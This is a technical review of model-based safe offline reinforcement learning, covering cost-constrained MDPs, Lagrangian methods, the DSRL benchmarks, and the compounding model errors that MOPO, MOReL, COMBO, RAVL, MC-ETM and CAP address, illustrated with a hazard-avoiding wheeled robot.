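# Model-based safe offline reinforcement learning: the existing methods and why there are few

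## The problem: reward, a safety limit and a fixed dataset

In safe offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns how to make decisions from a fixed set of recorded data. It must maximize reward while keeping a separate measure of harm, called the cost, under a limit. This approach is used for settings where trial and error is dangerous or expensive, such as industrial control, driving and healthcare. Some methods learn directly from the data, while model-based methods first use the data to build a simulator of the environment (a dynamics model) and then train or plan inside it.

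Researchers have applied model-based methods to this problem only a few times. In one recent example, *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use a learned simulator to generate accidents that their data lack. Most work is model-free. In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) assembled a code library that, as far as they knew, covered most categories of method then in the literature, and none of its methods is model-based. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier work and mentioned model-based methods only for ordinary offline reinforcement learning, which has no safety limit. Neither the library nor the review is exhaustive, but both suggest that model-based methods for this problem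 are rare.

The running example is a small wheeled robot that drives around an arena, earns points for reaching goal positions and must stay out of marked hazard zones. Its owners want a better controller, but they will not let a half-trained one steer the robot. They therefore have to train it using only the logs of thousands of past drives, some careful and some reckless.

### Reward, cost and the limit

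The state is the information the controller has at one moment, such as the robot's speed and the direction and distance of the goal and the hazards. The action is the controller's next command, here for steering and throttle. Each action leads to a new state and yields a reward, a number that here grows as the robot nears the goal. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a distribution over actions. An episode is one run from start to finish, a trajectory is the record of that run, and the reward return is the sum of its rewards.

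Many methods multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a goal that the robot reaches 100 steps from now counts for about 37% as much as one it reaches immediately. To choose well, the robot needs some idea of what follows from an action beyond the next step. It can get this from a critic, which is a learned estimate of the total discounted future reward, given the current state and often a candidate action.

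Safety enters as a second signal. At every step the environment also issues a cost, which is zero when nothing is wrong and positive when the robot is in a hazard. Costs add up to a cost return just as rewards do, and a second critic can estimate them. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) combines these pieces with a limit κ. Write R(π) for the expected reward return of a policy π, and C(π) for its expected cost return. The task is then to

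maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ κ.

A simpler design would subtract the cost from the reward and maximise the difference, but the owners would then have to decide beforehand how many goals one hazard is worth. With a CMDP they only have to decide how much cost they will tolerate, which is usually easier.

### Soft limits, hard limits and states that are already lost

C(π) is an average over episodes, so a policy can meet the limit even if some episodes have a very high cost. With κ = 25, a policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes and a cost of 250 in the tenth meets the limit exactly. A limit on the average is a soft constraint. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) consider soft constraints unacceptable for safety-critical industrial use and argue for a hard constraint, under which no step of any episode may violate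 the safety condition.

Zheng and colleagues give two reasons why setting κ to zero is not enough. First, costs are never negative, so a cost critic with even small errors will almost never output exactly zero, and very few policies will pass. Second, in some states no policy can satisfy the condition.

A car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards the end of a road 30 metres away. If its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 40 metres to stop. The car is still on the road, so its cost at this step is zero, but even with the brakes fully on it will leave the road at about 10 metres per second. A state is feasible if some policy can avoid every future violation from it, so the car's current state is safe but infeasible. To tell feasible states from infeasible ones, Zheng and colleagues use a function h that is positive when a state violates the safety condition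 and zero or negative otherwise. For each policy, they take the highest value h reaches from the current state onwards, then find the lowest such value that any policy can achieve. If it is zero or less, the state is feasible. From feasible states, the policy should pursue reward within the safe options. From infeasible states, it should ignore reward and keep the violation as small as it can, as the driver does by braking.

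Logged costs do not directly show this distinction, because the cost stays at zero until an accident happens. Some logs contain no accidents. Xue and colleagues describe data collection in which outside intervention stops a robot whenever it is about to hit an obstacle. The last recorded state looks safe, even though momentum would have carried the robot into the obstacle.

### What a fixed dataset rules out

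A robot that learns online can test its estimates. If its critic wrongly rates a gap between two hazards as passable, the robot drives into the gap, incurs the cost and corrects the estimate. A robot that learns offline cannot try the gap, so the wrong estimate stays.

Such errors do more harm than random noise would, because the policy selects for them. It is trained to choose the action with the highest predicted reward, and among actions missing from the logs, the highest prediction is often the most inflated one. Similarly, choosing the lowest predicted cost tends to favor actions whose danger the critic underestimates. The broader problem is called distribution shift, a mismatch between the states and actions in the data and those the new policy will encounter. The mismatch can also grow during a drive, since one unfamiliar action leads to an unfamiliar state, where there is even less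 data to guide the next choice.

The usual defence is a third requirement that keeps the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, meaning whatever policy or people produced the data. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) formulates the problem as maximising reward subject to the cost limit and a maximum statistical distance between the two policies. The paper notes that a tight restriction prevents the robot from driving much better than its logs, while loosening it allows the robot into situations where its estimates are worthless.

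A cost limit also makes small errors matter more. Liu and colleagues observe that a slight bias in a reward critic rarely changes much in ordinary offline learning. A cost critic, however, has to predict correctly whether the policy stays within a threshold. If it underestimates the cost, the algorithm applies no penalty and the policy becomes reckless. Overestimating the cost makes the policy so cautious that the robot barely moves.

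Model-free methods fit critics and a policy directly to the logged steps, or they imitate the better logged trajectories. They do not predict the state that follows an action. The robot's critic may estimate that a left turn here leads to a total cost of 3, but it does not predict where the robot will be after the turn.

Model-based methods first use the logged steps to learn a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, typically by minimising the squared prediction error. The policy can then be trained inside this model. It can start from a logged state, turn left where the logged driver turned right, and produce a new trajectory, called a rollout, at no risk to the machine. However, a rollout tests a guess only against a model learned from the same limited logs, and a policy can score well there merely by exploiting the model's errors, a problem called model exploitation.

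### A price on cost

Whichever route a method takes, it needs some way to enforce the limit. The most common tool is the Lagrange multiplier, a number λ ≥ 0 that acts as the price of one unit of cost. In place of the constrained problem, the algorithm works on

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − κ).

The policy tries to make L large and the multiplier tries to make it small. If the policy overspends, the bracket is positive, and a higher λ lowers L. If the policy stays under its limit, a lower λ does. One step of gradient descent on λ gives the update rule

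λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − κ)),

in which η is a small step size. Suppose that κ = 25, λ = 0.5 and η = 0.01. A policy with a cost return of 45 raises the price to 0.7. If the next policy answers with a cost return of 15, the price falls to 0.6. Where the limit never binds, λ sinks to zero and the problem becomes ordinary reward maximisation.

The penalty for cost can also be built into the data. Chemingui and colleagues replace each logged reward r with r − λ(c − (1 − γ)κ), where c is the logged cost. The term (1 − γ)κ spreads the allowance κ over time, so that its discounted sum over all steps is exactly κ. Any offline algorithm designed without safety constraints can then train on the relabelled data, and only λ remains to be set.

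The Lagrangian method works online, although cost oscillates around the limit during training. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, compared a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with its Lagrangian version on tasks that limit a robot's speed. Adding the multiplier reduced cost by 98% and reward by 45%. During training, however, the Lagrangian version spent more time far above or far below the limit than a rival method without a multiplier. This happens because λ keeps rising as long as the policy exceeds the limit, so λ is already too high by the time the policy complies. A PID controller, a tool from control engineering, adjusts λ using the current size and trend of the violation as well as its accumulated total. In the same comparison, it reduced the largest deviations from the limit.

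Lagrangian methods have a deeper problem offline, because updating the multiplier requires C(π). An online learner can run the policy for a few episodes and add up the cost, but an offline learner has to estimate the cost of a policy that has never run, using data that other policies produced. Chemingui and colleagues call such estimates highly unstable, and each error affects the next value of the multiplier. They report that earlier Lagrangian methods tend either to oscillate or to settle on policies so cautious that they get almost no reward.

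### The common test bed

Much of the evidence in this field comes from one family of simulated tasks. Ji and colleagues built this suite, Safety-Gymnasium, by extending OpenAI's Safety Gym, and it simulates robots on the MuJoCo physics engine. In its Goal task, the robot drives to a target, and a new target then appears at a random place. In Button it must touch the highlighted button, in Push it moves a box to a target, and in Circle it follows a circular path without crossing a boundary. Velocity tasks reward legged robots for speed but penalise them for going too fast. The robot incurs a cost when it enters areas called hazards, and other tasks add fragile vases or moving obstacles. Task names combine the robot, the task and a difficulty level, as *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) explains, so the running example corresponds to CarGoal1.

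Liu and colleagues recorded more than 75,000 trajectories for offline learning, covering 38 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a similar suite called BulletSafetyGym, and the driving simulator MetaDrive. They call the datasets DSRL and the accompanying library of algorithms OSRL. Each dataset holds seven arrays: observations, next observations, actions, rewards, costs, and two markers for how an episode ended. Apart from the costs, the format follows D4RL, the standard collection of datasets for ordinary offline learning.

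Liu and colleagues generated the trajectories by training several online safe-learning algorithms under many different safety limits, then pooled the results and thinned out near-duplicates. The behaviour in the data therefore ranges from overly cautious to reckless, and violations are common. Logs from a real plant or vehicle would probably contain far fewer violations, so a method that learns what is dangerous from thousands of recorded crashes relies on data that its eventual users may not have.

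DSRL reports two scores. Normalised reward places a policy's reward return on a scale from the lowest to the highest return known for the task. Normalised cost is the policy's cost return divided by the limit κ, with a tiny constant added to both to avoid division by zero. A policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1, and the convention is to compare rewards only among safe policies.

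A normalised cost is hard to interpret without knowing the limit κ, because κ is the divisor. For example, behaviour cloning imitates the logged actions and ignores the limit, yet its reported safety on CarGoal1 differs between papers. Liu and colleagues give it a normalised cost of 0.33, which is comfortably safe, while Zheng and colleagues give it 1.54, which is unsafe. The first figure is an average over limits of 20, 40 and 80, and the second uses a single limit of 10. The raw costs are roughly 11 and 15 per episode, so most of the gap between "safe" and "unsafe" comes from the different limits.

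Averaging normalised costs over several limits can also hide a violation. A policy with a raw cost of 30 scores 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 against the three limits, and the mean of 0.875 counts as safe although the policy exceeds the strictest limit by 50%. Rewards also vary with the limit. On a task in which a ball-shaped robot follows a circle, the method of Chemingui and colleagues earned a normalised reward of 0.62 under a limit of 5 and 0.76 under a limit of 40. A method can therefore look better because it was given a looser limit.

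This soft scoring also applies to methods that aim for zero violations. Zheng and colleagues trained a policy under a hard constraint, and its normalised cost of 0.83 on CarGoal1 counts as a pass. At a limit of 10, the policy still incurs about 8 units of cost in an average episode.

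## Why a dynamics model learned from a fixed dataset goes wrong

A policy trained inside a dynamics model depends on the model's predictions, which tend to be least accurate where training leads the policy. Most research on this problem comes from ordinary offline reinforcement learning, which has a reward but no cost limit, and the safe model-based methods build on that research.

### Thin coverage and sudden jumps

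Training reduces the dynamics model's average error over the logged steps, and a manoeuvre that makes up one step in ten thousand barely affects that average. If the robot's drivers almost never turned sharply at full throttle, the model can predict such turns badly and still have a very low average error.

More data would help there, but some one-step errors come from the form of the model. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted several kinds of model to a one-dimensional system in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The system's next state jumps when the state or the action passes 0.5 or −0.5. A standard network trained on squared error smoothed over the jumps, predicting intermediate values that the system never produces. Physical contact causes similar jumps. When a robot might either hit a post and stop or just miss it and drive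 on, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error lies between the two outcomes and may put the robot inside the post.

### How one-step errors compound

In a rollout, each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. Suppose that every one-step prediction is off by at most ε, and that the real system stretches differences by a factor of at most L per step, so that two nearby states end up at most L times as far apart. If the simulated state is off by eₙ after n steps, the next step stretches that error and adds a new one:

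eₙ₊₁ ≤ L·eₙ + ε.

A rollout that starts from a logged state has no error at the start, so after n steps

eₙ ≤ ε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1).

With ε = 0.01 metres and L = 1.1, the model could misplace the robot by up to about 6 centimetres after 5 steps and 11.6 metres after 50. Halving ε delays the point at which the bound reaches 11.6 metres by only about seven steps. The system itself matters more than the model's accuracy. With L = 0.9, differences shrink at each step, and the bound never exceeds 10 centimetres, however long the rollout.

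This calculation is a worst case, since real errors partly cancel. But it also underestimates the error in one respect, because it holds ε constant, and the one-step error is larger once a simulated robot has drifted away from the logged states. The problem has remained through several generations of architecture. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) still lists compounding prediction errors among the field's persistent challenges.

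### Optimisation favours the errors

Policy training favors actions whose returns a dynamics model overestimates, just as it favors actions that a critic overestimates. For example, suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that all have a true return of 10, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2. The plan with the highest estimate will have a predicted return of around 16.5 but will still earn only 10. This is the simplest form of model exploitation, and it gets worse as the planner compares more plans.

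In *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients*, Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023) test planning on a cart-pole, a cart that must swing a hinged pole upright by moving back and forth. They learned the dynamics from data and planned 60 steps ahead. Without a penalty for uncertainty, the plan left the region that the training data covered.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) stress in *MOPO* that offline learning never collects the new data that would correct such a mistake. They tested MBPO, a model-based algorithm designed for online use, on logs of a simulated four-legged robot running straight ahead, after changing the reward so that the robot had to run at a 30-degree angle. The best logged episode scored 2,312 points under the new reward, and MBPO's policy scored 14. A policy does not always exploit the model's errors, though. On a similar task, in which a robot had to jump although its logs showed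 only running, MBPO scored 2,971 points, against 1,809 for the best logged episode.

### Uncertainty estimates fail in the same places

An obvious remedy is to identify where the model is unreliable and keep the policy away from those regions. The usual tool is an ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same data from different random initial weights. Their predictions are similar where data are plentiful but can differ where there is too little data to constrain them, so the difference between predictions serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

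However, the networks in an ensemble can agree on a wrong prediction. They share their data, architecture and training objective, so they can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Suh and colleagues note that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty, and that their disagreement can have local minima far from any data. A planner that follows the gradient of the penalty may settle in one of these minima. On the cart-pole, a planner that sampled many candidate plans did better under an ensemble penalty than one that followed gradients, which Suh and colleagues take as a sign of such false minima. Optimisation also pushes a policy towards regions where the reward estimate is too high and the uncertainty estimate too low.

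Suh and colleagues instead propose penalizing distance to the nearest data. If the model's error can grow by at most a known amount per unit of distance, the error anywhere is at most the error at the nearest logged point plus that rate times the distance to it. But the rate is hard to know. Estimating it by comparing errors at pairs of logged points again uses data from the covered region to judge the uncovered one.

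### Accurate predictions and good decisions

Squared error penalizes errors of the same size equally, wherever they occur. A 5-centimetre error doesn't affect the robot's decision in the middle of an empty floor, but at the edge of a hazard it can make the robot choose the wrong action. A model can therefore improve its average accuracy on open floor without becoming any better for choosing actions, and may even become worse.

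Some systems avoid this by changing what the model predicts. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learns a model that predicts only the quantities its planner needs, as Zidan and colleagues describe. Most offline methods keep the standard objective and handle the consequences when they train the policy.

### Short rollouts

MBPO limits compounding error by keeping rollouts short. It samples many states from the dataset, runs the current policy in the model for k steps from each, and stores the simulated steps. It then trains the critic and the policy on a mixture of simulated and logged steps. With k = 5 and the numbers above, the error bound stays at 0.06. Because the rollouts start from states throughout the logs, the simulated data can still cover late stages of an episode that a five-step rollout from the beginning would never reach.

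The drawback of short rollouts is that the critic has to estimate all the return after step k. With γ = 0.99, a constant reward and k = 5, the rollout covers only about 5% of the total discounted return, and the other 95% comes from the critic. The policy is also never trained on states more than k steps from a logged state. Short rollouts therefore rely much less on the dynamics model and much more on the critic, which also has problems with unfamiliar states.

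### MOPO: paying for uncertainty

MOPO (model-based offline policy optimisation) follows MBPO but subtracts a penalty from the simulated reward. Yu and colleagues derive it from the gap between a policy's return in the model and its return in reality. Let R(π) be the true discounted return of a policy π, R̂(π) its return inside the model, and V(s) the true return that π would collect from state s onwards. For each state s and action a, with s′ as the next state, define

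G(s, a) = E[V(s′)] under the model − E[V(s′)] under the real dynamics.

G measures how much one simulated step flatters the policy. Now take a real episode and replace its steps by simulated ones, beginning with the first. Each replacement changes the expected return by the discounted G of that step, and together the changes add up to

R̂(π) − R(π) = γ Ê[G(s, a)],

where Ê stands for the discounted sum over the states and actions that π visits in the model. Since R̂(π) is just Ê[r(s, a)], rearranging gives

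R(π) = Ê[r(s, a) − γG(s, a)] ≥ Ê[r(s, a) − γ|G(s, a)|].

Nobody can compute G, because it contains the true V. But if rewards never exceed r_max in size, V never exceeds c = r_max/(1 − γ), and so |G| is at most c times the distance between the model's distribution over next states and the real one. (The distance here is the total variation distance, which compares the probabilities that the two distributions assign.) Suppose that some function u(s, a) is never smaller than this distance. Setting λ = γc then yields

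R(π) ≥ Ê[r(s, a) − λu(s, a)].

The penalised reward r − λu therefore gives a return that the true return cannot fall below, and MOPO trains the policy to maximise it. (This λ is a fixed weight on uncertainty and has nothing to do with the Lagrange multiplier that prices cost.)

The accompanying theorem compares the resulting policy π̂ with every alternative π:

R(π̂) ≥ max over π of {R(π) − 2λÊ[u(s, a)]}.

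The factor 2 appears because the penalty subtracts λÊ[u] from the alternative policy's return, and the model may underestimate that return by as much again. Since u is small along the logged trajectories, the learned policy should do at least about as well as the behaviour policy. It will also come close to the best possible policy if that policy stays where the model is accurate.

All this depends on u being large enough everywhere, including where there are no data. In practice, each network in MOPO's ensemble predicts a mean and a spread for the next state, and u is the largest of these spreads. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this choice has no theoretical guarantee, and they leave λ for the user to tune. The theoretical value of λ would often be too large to use. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99 it is 99, so an uncertainty of 0.01 would cancel almost the entire reward of a step. The penalty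 u also counts prediction errors that leave the policy's future return unchanged, for which G is zero.

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on D4RL tasks with three simulated walking or hopping robots: halfcheetah, hopper and walker2d. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert. On the halfcheetah medium-expert data, which comes from a mixture of good and mediocre policies, the penalty raised the score from 9.7 for plain MBPO to 63.3. On the hopper medium-expert data, it lowered the score from 56.0 to 23.7, while simple imitation scored 111.9. The penalty made the greatest difference on the task of running at an angle, where MOPO scored 2,531 points, slightly more than the best logged episode, and MBPO scored 14.

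### MOReL and COMBO

Kidambi and colleagues' *MOReL* (2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is unknown if the ensemble members' predictions for it differ by more than a threshold, a rule that *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out in detail. When a simulated policy tries an unknown pair, the model moves it into an extra state called HALT, which has a large negative reward and no exit. If the robot's logs contain no drives through one corner of the arena, entering that corner in simulation ends the episode with a large penalty.

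A hard stop prevents the policy from collecting imaginary rewards that the model predicts beyond the boundary, however large they are. It also rules out a route that briefly leaves the region the dataset covers and then returns. MOPO's gradual penalty permits such a route if the reward outweighs the penalty, which Yu and colleagues present as a possible advantage. Both methods need the ensemble to detect when the policy is outside the region the dataset covers.

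Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, avoid uncertainty estimates altogether, having found them inaccurate in some offline problems. COMBO changes how the critic learns. Writing Q(s, a) for the critic's value, each update minimises

β(E_sim[Q(s, a)] − E_log[Q(s, a)]) + ½E_mix[(Q(s, a) − y)²].

The last term is the usual one, which fits the critic to a target y (the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state) on a mixture of logged and simulated steps. The first term, scaled by β, lowers values for the states and actions that the policy visits in the model and raises them for logged ones. These two effects roughly cancel where simulated and logged steps are similar, so the term mainly lowers values for whatever the policy does in simulation that is not in the logs.

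COMBO extends conservative Q-learning (CQL), a model-free algorithm that lowers the value of actions missing from the dataset, but only at states the dataset contains. COMBO can also learn about states outside the dataset, and it penalises the value of unfamiliar states and actions. Yu, Kumar and colleagues prove that with this penalty the critic gives a lower bound on the true value, and they report the best score at the time on 9 of 12 D4RL datasets. However, the penalty applies whether or not the model predicts well, so COMBO also lowers the value of unfamiliar states that the model predicts accurately.

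Other methods apply the pessimism elsewhere. *CROP* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) builds it into the reward model by training it to match logged rewards while giving low rewards to random actions. The reduction is inversely proportional to how often the behaviour policy chose the action, so common actions keep almost their full reward. MORE, the algorithm in the power-plant system DeepThermal, filters the simulated data before training on them. Safe methods can apply the same kind of penalty to predicted cost.

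### When a perfect model makes things worse

MOPO's theorem implies that a perfect model, with u = 0 everywhere, leads to the optimal policy. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and changing nothing else. With no model error, every uncertainty penalty becomes zero, so all methods that rely on one become the same algorithm. They used MOBILE, a strong method from 2023 that penalises disagreement about values, to represent these methods and compared it with their own method, RAVL.

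| D4RL dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

The cause lies in the short rollouts. Suppose that rollouts last five steps and that some spot in the arena is exactly five steps from the nearest logged state. A rollout can end there, but no rollout ever continues from there. The critic's update is

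Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, π(s′)).

Each value update changes the value at s and uses the value at the next state s′ as part of the target. Training never corrects the value of a distant state that appears only as s′, so that value stays at whatever the network happens to output. If the output is too high, the policy learns to move toward that state, and the overestimate spreads to the states that lead there. Sims and colleagues call a state edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it at step k but no policy can reach it sooner.

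Sims and colleagues isolated the effect with a point that moves on a plane, where the next position is the current position plus the action. The algorithm had the exact dynamics, but its rollouts lasted 10 steps instead of the full 30. Performance improved for about 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to move toward places it had never visited, and after about 160 rounds it headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of reward, while the critic's values grew without limit. The failure disappeared when they inserted the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which affected 0.4% of states during training.

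With a perfect model, there would be no reason to cut rollouts short, and full-length rollouts would remove the problem. But the experiment is also relevant to imperfect models, because it offers a different explanation of why uncertainty penalties work. On D4RL, with a learned model and no penalty, the critic's values exploded. Exaggerated rewards would have had to be around 100 million to produce such values, but the simulated rewards stayed below 10. Sims and colleagues also found that the usual penalties tend to be high where their measure of edge-of-reach states is high, presumably because both grow with distance from the data. They conclude that the penalties work largely by accident and protect less as models improve.

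RAVL drops the penalty on the dynamics and trains several critics, using the lowest of their estimates as the target. The critics disagree most at edge-of-reach states, whose values training never corrects, so the minimum is lowest there. With learned dynamics models, RAVL performs about as well as MOBILE. Sims and colleagues note that dynamics models for the main D4RL tasks are already very accurate, which leaves edge-of-reach states as the larger problem. Errors in the dynamics could matter more in systems that are harder to model, such as those with frequent contact, and they suggest combining the dynamics penalty with the minimum over critics.

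### Recent work: sharper models, or longer rollouts

MC-ETM (Fang et al., 2026) addresses the jumps that ordinary networks smooth over. Its energy-based model takes a state, an action and a candidate next state and outputs one number, the energy, which should be low for plausible candidates. To predict the next state, the algorithm starts from a rough guess and repeatedly moves it towards lower energy, adding a little random noise. If two outcomes are possible, both can have low energy while the impossible average between them has high energy.

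Training an energy-based dynamics model lowers the energy of real next states and raises that of false ones, but obviously unrealistic false states add little to the training. Fang and colleagues therefore compress real next states into a short code, disturb the code slightly and decode it, which produces false states that look almost real. The energy also serves as a warning signal, and the rollout stops if even the best candidate for the next state has an energy above a threshold, much as in MOReL. Otherwise, the algorithm subtracts a penalty based on how much the ensemble's predicted states differ in value, which is closer to what matters for a decision than how much the states themselves differ.

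Averaged over 12 D4RL datasets, MC-ETM scores 80.8, against 80.0 for MOBILE, 70.3 for MOPO and 66.8 for COMBO. The best model-free method in the comparison, EDAC, scores 76.0. The lead over MOBILE is small, and the MC-ETM preprint still has a placeholder where its conclusion should state the improvement. Comparisons across papers also need care, because MOPO's scores in its original paper average only about 37 on the same robots and types of data. Revised datasets and better tuning have probably raised its score by more than the gaps between most of these methods.

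The ablations, in which Fang and colleagues removed one component at a time, are more informative than the ranking. On the hopper medium data, the full method scores 107.0, compared with 98.7 without the near-real false examples and 69.3 without the value penalty. The order is the same for the other two robots, so most of the benefit depends on pessimism even with a more accurate model. When Fang and colleagues reran the official code for EMPO, an earlier energy-based method, it averaged 35.3, far below its published results. They attribute the low score to EMPO's penalty, which uses disagreement about states, but a failed replication could have other causes.

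MC-ETM is still subject to the older constraints. Its rollouts last five steps, and its predictions take five to six times as long as those of an ordinary network. Fang and colleagues also tuned the energy threshold and the penalty weight separately for each dataset, with thresholds from −10 to 5. The robot's owners have no safe way to try each setting, as one can in a benchmark's simulator, and Sims and colleagues call such tuning particularly impractical offline.

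*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) drops the pessimism. Longer rollouts are attractive because they leave less of the return for the critic to estimate. With γ = 0.99, the critic's share of the discounted return falls from 95% after 5 steps to about 13% after 200. The paper's algorithm, NEUBAY, is Bayesian. Bayesian methods generally treat the members of an ensemble as competing hypotheses about the real system and train one policy to do well on average across them. Such a policy needs memory, because only its recent experience shows which hypothesis fits. NEUBAY uses recurrent networks, which carry information forward from earlier steps. The paper also proves that a Bayesian approach can have an advantage over a conservative one.

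A policy of this kind can adapt to conditions that a pessimistic policy would avoid, but it has to act before it can tell which conditions it is in. The robot might discover that the floor is slippery only when it skids, which does little harm on open floor but could carry it into a nearby hazard.

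## What changes when the model must also predict safety costs

Under a cost limit κ, the dynamics model must be accurate enough both to predict which policy earns more and to establish that a policy's cost return stays below κ. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) bounds the error in predicted cost and gives a way to allow for it. The paper's algorithm, CAP, learns online, with real episodes between rounds of training. The mathematics also applies to a fixed dataset, but an important part of the algorithm does not.

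### The cost simulation lemma

Let C(π) be the true discounted cost return of a policy π, Ĉ(π) its cost return inside the model, and V_c(s) the true cost return that π would collect from state s onwards. Replacing the steps of a real episode by simulated ones, as in the derivation of MOPO, gives

C(π) − Ĉ(π) = γ Ê[E_real V_c(s′) − E_model V_c(s′)].

As before, Ê is the discounted sum over the states and actions that π visits in the model. The bracket measures how much more future cost follows from the real next state than from the predicted one.

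Nobody knows V_c. Ma and colleagues assume only that V_c, divided by some constant β, belongs to a known class of functions. They then define d(s, a) as the largest difference in expected value that any function in this class can show between the model's next state and the real one. The cost simulation lemma follows directly:

C(π) ≤ Ĉ(π) + γβ Ê[d(s, a)].

The true cost return is at most the predicted one plus the model's error along the simulated trajectory, multiplied by how much future cost can depend on a single step. If each step costs between 0 and 1, V_c lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so β can be 1/(1 − γ) with d as the total variation distance.

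The lemma becomes a penalty as in MOPO, with a function u(s, a) that is never smaller than d(s, a). Training then uses the cost c + γβu in place of c. Any policy that keeps this penalised cost under the limit in the model satisfies

C(π) ≤ Ê[c(s, a) + γβu(s, a)] ≤ κ,

so it also keeps the real cost under the limit.

### What the bound can certify

Suppose that γ = 0.99, the cost is at most 1 per step, the limit is 10 and the predicted cost return is 8. Suppose also that the total variation distance between the model's next state and the real one is 0.01 at every step. The discounted steps add up to 100, so Ê[d] is 1 and β is 100. The true cost return could then be up to 0.99 × 100 × 1 = 99 higher than predicted, which gives an upper bound of 107. The cost return can never exceed 100 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing. To keep the error within the gap of 2 between the prediction and the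 limit, the distance would have to be at most about 0.0002 at every step.

The figure of 99 is a worst case, in which every model error leaves out the greatest possible future cost. How close the real error comes to it depends largely on whether the robot can recover from a mistake. Suppose the model predicts that the robot will avoid all hazards, but the robot actually has a 1% chance of entering one at each step. The model's error is 0.01 whether or not the robot can get out, but the robot's discounted cost return is about 1 if it always leaves one step later and about 50 if it gets stuck for good.

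The lemma assumes the cost function is known. If the algorithm must learn the cost function too, underestimating the cost by 0.02 per step adds up to 2 and uses up all the slack.

With a small number of states and actions, Ma and colleagues can calculate u from the data. If the dataset contains action a in state s n times, they set

u(s, a) = √(|S| ln(4|S||A|/δ) / 8n),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy that meets the penalised limit in the model also meets the real one. The proof does not rely on trials, so it also applies to a fixed dataset of independent samples.

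But this requires an enormous amount of data. On a grid with 64 cells and 4 actions, with δ = 0.05, u stays above 1 until a state-action pair has appeared about 80 times. Until then the bound is uninformative, because total variation distance never exceeds 1. Reducing u to 0.0002 would require each pair to appear about two billion times. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty can be so large that no policy passes.

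### A penalty weight tuned by real costs

CAP therefore replaces the factor γβ with an adjustable weight w, and u with a rough estimate, which for robots is the same ensemble spread as in MOPO. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Train the dynamics model on all the data so far.
2. In the model, find the behaviour with the highest predicted reward among those with Ê[c + wu] ≤ κ.
3. Run it in the real environment for an episode, record its cost return C(π) and add the new steps to the data.
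4. Update the weight: w ← max(0, w + α(C(π) − κ)), where α is a small step size.

On small grids, CAP solves the second step exactly by linear programming. On robots, it uses a planner that samples 500 action sequences and simulates each one. If at least 50 meet the penalised limit, the planner keeps the 50 with the highest reward. Otherwise, it keeps the 50 with the lowest cost. It then samples new sequences similar to those it kept and repeats.

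The fourth step updates w in the same way as a Lagrange multiplier, but w sets the size of the penalty for uncertainty. Ma and colleagues compared this adaptive weight with fixed weights on a simulated legged robot whose safety cost is its speed, training each version for about 100 episodes.

| Penalty weight | Reward return | Cost (limit 152) | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588 | 198.1 | 80 |
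| 0.1 | 1,774 | 179.9 | 70 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 111.5 | 0 |
| 10 | −37 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 1,456 | 144.3 | 1.7 |

A weight of 0.1 is far too low, and a weight of 10 stops the robot from learning to run. A weight of 1 is safe but gets about a quarter less reward than the adaptive version. The right value also varies between problems. On 100 randomly generated grids, the adaptive version never violated the limit during training, while every fixed weight violated it on some grids.

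An offline method can carry out the first two steps but not the third, so it has no real C(π) for the update. Using the model's prediction Ĉ(π) instead would be circular. If the model fails to predict a hazard, the predicted cost is low, and the update reduces the penalty where it is needed. Ma and colleagues leave the offline case to future work.

*Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner, 2021) also relies on real trials. Its bound starts from a policy whose real cost return is known and limits how much higher a new policy's cost return can be. The allowance for error is zero if the two policies are identical, however inaccurate the model is. Online, the robot can change its policy slightly, measure the cost and adjust the policy again.

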